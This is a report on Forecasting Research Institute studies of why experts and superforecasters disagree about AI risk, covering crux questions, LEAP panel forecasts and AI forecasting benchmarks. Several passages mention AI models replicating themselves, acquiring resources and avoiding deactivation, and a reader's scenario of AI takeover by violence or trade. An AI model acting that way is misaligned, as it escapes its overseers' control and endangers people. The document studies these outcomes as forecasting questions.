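| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that people who reason well would do so only if important new evidence had appeared, and doubt that this is simple deference. But the median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds.

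Some of these answers are fragile. FRI asked twice about a series of incidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if such incidents occurred was 37%. After about an hour's thought, it was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% or lower to 90% or higher.

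### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. FRI therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer. The measure of disagreement between beliefs a and b adds the distances in both directions:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

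VOD = G now − [w × G if the event happens + (1 − w) × G if it does not]

Here w is the pair's joint probability of the event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

In principle, one question could settle almost all of a disagreement about AI risk. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so they will agree by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that this question would achieve 99.3% of the maximum VOD.

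The study's best real crux fell far short of that. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

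Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a pair near the middle of the range, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
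| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. A negative one would bring them closer, almost entirely because Yael would relax. Their joint probability of a positive finding is 22.17%, so the reassuring answer counts for more, but the other cancels much of its effect. On the logarithmic scale, their expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off the original gap leaves 21.48 points, the figure that Rosenberg and colleagues report. (A simple weighted average of the two gaps gives a similar 21.67.)

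Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of having to do so. To be consistent, anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that their estimate will rise above 1% should already put the risk above 0.1%.

Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some concerned participants thought it would be mildly reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. One skeptic replied that the models might barely meet the criteria, and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen safeguards.

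The question about alignment researchers had the opposite effect, increasing expected disagreement by 10.33% for the median pair. The concerned member of that pair would become more worried if the researchers did not change their minds, which was the more likely outcome, while the skeptic would not change their view either way.

### Searching for better questions

FRI had also been developing a more systematic way to find cruxes, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might happen on the way to some final outcome, with a new probability for that outcome after each event. FRI built its trees in stages:

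1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
2. They then named events that would change that probability, usually at three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, given the events before it.
3. FRI staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answer.
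4. Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute's thought, which helped FRI choose a shorter list.
5. The same eight spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained, and 11 concerned experts answered a random selection. FRI ranked the questions by VOI.
6. Seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions, which allowed FRI to draw a full tree.

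FRI compared the questions from the interviews with popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison was rather easy to win, since people who write questions for forecasting platforms don't usually look for clues to extinction risk. One person could also strongly affect an average. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. It scored 3.55% of the maximum among superforecasters, mainly because of one respondent, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That respondent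 in effect placed half of the total risk in worlds where the event occurs.

The concerned experts also ranked that question first for 2030, so the groups' interests overlapped more here than in the adversarial collaboration. But only five experts answered it, and the eight superforecasters had all taken part in the collaboration.

FRI also asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the concerned experts well to guess which questions those experts would find informative. For 2030, their rankings were strongly negatively correlated with the experts' own. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that people can know a group's arguments well and still misjudge what would change its members' minds.

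In August 2024, Metaculus began *Conditional Trees*, a question series in which the public can forecast the four most informative indicators and the risk of extinction given each of them.

### The same dangers on different timetables

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when FRI asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

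In interviews, skeptics explained why powerful AI might take centuries to become dominant. Some important tasks could take a long time to automate, as driving has, and machines may be slow to acquire the physical skills they need to control resources. Societies might also choose not to use the technology widely. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

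FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of AI.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

These are separate medians, so the columns do not add up. The two groups nearly agree in the last row, but that row covers very different outcomes. The median probability that AI will intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the skeptics.

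The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Ten participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some of the eight reasoned that people must have learned to control AI to profit from it so much.

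### What counts as a catastrophe?

FRI defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. One forum reader estimated that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk from AI. The reader argued that in a typical takeover, the economy would grow enormously and the AI systems would keep some people alive. The systems might kill billions while taking control, or gain power gradually through trade and diplomacy without killing anyone.

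The researchers replied that their concerned advisers had thought the definition covered enough of the danger. They had also asked participants how likely it was that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%, so the gap remained large under a less extreme definition. Limited further data suggested that the ranking of cruxes would not change much either.

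That answers the objection for violent takeovers but not for peaceful ones. FRI's closest question to a peaceful takeover was about AI displacing humans. The researchers concede that this question is "highly imperfect" because it includes futures in which people willingly hand decisions to trustworthy AI advisers. They said they would use the reader's suggestions when writing future questions about takeover.

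### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and asked why humans would do better alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

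One concerned participant traced much of the gap to which outcome each group treats as the default. Skeptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list what must go right for it to survive. If extinction requires five failures, each with a 40% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 1%. If survival requires five successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Both calculations multiply the probabilities correctly, and neither group can easily show that the other has listed the wrong conditions.

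A forum commenter questioned whether this is a difference in worldview, arguing that FRI would need to show that concerned people also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter thought the style of argument came from the position itself, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while a skeptic can point to the past.

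Personality may be part of the reason. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences, and one forum commenter suggested that it might be more inclined to see the world as dangerous. FRI has so far offered only informal evidence about temperament: the skeptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and kept in close touch by email.

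## Do experts and superforecasters still disagree about AI?

The typical expert and the typical superforecaster now give similar answers to most questions about AI progress in FRI's surveys, which it has run regularly since 2025 with much larger groups than before. Both groups have continued to underestimate the technology. It is less clear whether they still differ widely on the risk of catastrophe.

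### A panel without a debate

Most of the new evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025 and plans to run for about three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 people from AI policy, 76 from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists and 68 economists. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had taken part in its earlier studies.

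Roughly once a month, panellists answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. They work alone because debate had resolved so little disagreement in the XPT. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

FRI also changed how it recruits experts. For the XPT it had relied on volunteers, but for LEAP it listed prominent people in each field, such as highly cited authors and staff at leading AI companies, and invited them. People with ties to effective altruism were still more likely to accept, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. When FRI gave their answers less weight to correct for this, the overall results barely changed.

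Murphy and colleagues compared experts and superforecasters on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The two groups did not differ significantly on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Some of the differences were large. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters were more optimistic about medicine. They expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same general pattern in the fourth survey.

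With only 60 superforecasters, FRI could easily have missed moderate differences. But the experts differ from one another far more than the median expert differs from the median superforecaster. On whether AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 30% or less and another quarter gave at least 81%. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.) Profession explains little of this disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert with each other, only 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not consistently more skeptical than people who work at AI companies.

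Rosenberg has been surprised by how few experts in industry and policy expect the transformative changes that AI company leaders predict. FRI plans to collect more forecasts from people who expect such changes.

### The "23% chance" of rapid progress

FRI misreported one of LEAP's most prominent results. FRI had described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best human minds, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in months or less. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

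FRI had instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for reality. Suppose an expert is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose "moderate". She should answer 23% for "rapid", even though she sees no chance that it will be the most popular choice.

The blogger titotal published a full account of the error and, according to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's launch post, played an important part in getting it corrected. FRI changed both the report and the post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction weakens FRI's comparison between its panel and the heads of AI companies, but the experts' forecasts on specific questions still imply slower progress than those executives predict.

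### Timelines in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AGI. It now defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. FRI also repeated a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The table gives figures from FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

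| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (median) | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as rated in 2025 (mean) | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| AI's impact by 2040, as rated in 2026 (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. FRI defined advanced AI differently then, but superforecasters no longer seem to have longer timelines than experts. They also raised their rating of AI's impact by 0.39 points in nine months, about twice as much as experts did, halving the gap between the two groups.

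The AGI dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert and the median superforecaster both considered 80% likely. On that condition, the experts' median forecasts were a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. An expert with those views would put the overall chance of arrival at 50% by about 2057, after accounting for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100.

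### Does the gap on catastrophe persist?

FRI returned to catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. It kept the XPT's 10% threshold for a catastrophe but asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030. These are the expert medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
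| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The text of FRI's summary does not give superforecasters' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the sixfold gap the XPT found for 2100 has narrowed. The groups gave similar forecasts about lesser dangers. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These answers are weak evidence about the larger disagreement, because someone can believe that AI will cause a serious industrial accident and still think it very unlikely to kill 800 million people.

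The experts' 2% and 10% do not show that experts have become less worried since AI experts gave 12% in the XPT, because the new figures are conditional on slow and rapid progress. As with the 2023 cruxes, a person's overall estimate is the weighted average of her conditional ones. If she gives 2%, 5% and 10% for slow, moderate and rapid progress, and considers the scenarios 30%, 50% and 20% likely, her overall estimate is 5.1%. FRI's summary has no figure for moderate progress, and the panel's 23% for rapid progress can't serve as a weight because it is not a probability. Even with those figures, group medians don't combine in this way. The experts are also different people, and FRI recruited them by a different method.

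The fivefold difference between the columns for 2050 and 2100 is also not purely the effect of faster AI. If progress turns out to be rapid, forecasters will also learn other things, such as that governments did not slow it down. FRI says only that the conditional questions partially identify the added risk.

FRI asked about benefits in its next survey, in June and July. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 in the rapid scenario and 1.65 million in the slow one. Superforecasters expected smaller differences between the two scenarios. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses the best human minds, the median expert expected advanced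 economies to grow by only 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

### The forecasts so far

Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist, compared many of the panel's early forecasts with events. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with FRI's.

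| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
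| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026 |

Todd was not a neutral judge, because he had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also criticises his own forecasts, including the 7% chance he gave that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. And he agrees with the many forecasters who expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

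The Millennium forecasts show how much a score can depend on the date in the question. For the same event, the median expert's forecast of 60% by 2040 has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, while 20% by 2030 scores 0.64 and 10% by 2027 scores 0.81. Experts thought AI would probably succeed eventually but were badly wrong about when. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for a result of this kind was even later, about 2054.

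The panellists' explanations help to show what went wrong. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Google DeepMind's claim in January 2025 that it was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. That was the problem AI solved, though OpenAI solved it first. One mathematician who gave a low probability thought existing AI could produce only results that would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". Others gave low probabilities mainly because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made the early dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do.

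Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI, despite these misses. One reason to take that view is that the misses are closely related. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four events a 10% chance. If the events are independent, the chance that all four happen is 1 in 10,000. If they all depend on whether AI gets much better at reasoning, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10, and a forecaster with sound methods could appear wrong about all four.

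That defence gets weaker each time forecasters underestimate AI, as they did in the XPT and again in LEAP. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

Judging by Todd's account, at least part of the error can be corrected. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

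Underestimating AI's abilities can also lead to underestimating its risks. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity study expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but it had already done so. By the experts' own reasoning, the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic was therefore probably closer to their 1.5% estimate than to their 0.3% one, unless safeguards reduced it. Similarly, the faster AI improves before 2030, the further the LEAP experts should move from their 2% estimate of catastrophe toward their 10% one.

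### AI forecasters

Since 2024 FRI has also run ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI systems with those of superforecasters. FRI generates the benchmark's "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes its "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, made by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several language models. It was among the first systems to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which tend to require more judgment about one-off events.

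AI beat the superforecasters' benchmark sooner than even superforecasters expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a LEAP survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected this to happen by 2028, experts by 2030, and the public by 2033. Many superforecasters also doubted that it would prove much. FRI tests new systems every two weeks, and one respondent pointed out that with enough attempts, one of them will eventually get a good score by luck.

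Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams usually do better than individuals. The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because FRI had earlier found that one model's forecasts matched the market prices it was given almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. Copying a good price can earn a good score, but it doesn't help with a question like whether AI will cause human extinction, which has no reliable market price.

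FRI scheduled a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but Metaculus already has a more recent comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in that summer's contest, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but AI's apparent progress isn't due only to comparison with an old human baseline.

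In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, largely because an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, and for one question its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

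Cheap AI forecasts would let FRI ask far more conditional questions like those it used in its search for cruxes, and would let officials compare many more policies. When FRI tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago, they did much worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters.

Questions about cause and effect are even harder, because nobody can rerun history with a different policy. FRI is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. FRI also expects to have a better measure of their conditional forecasting within a few months.
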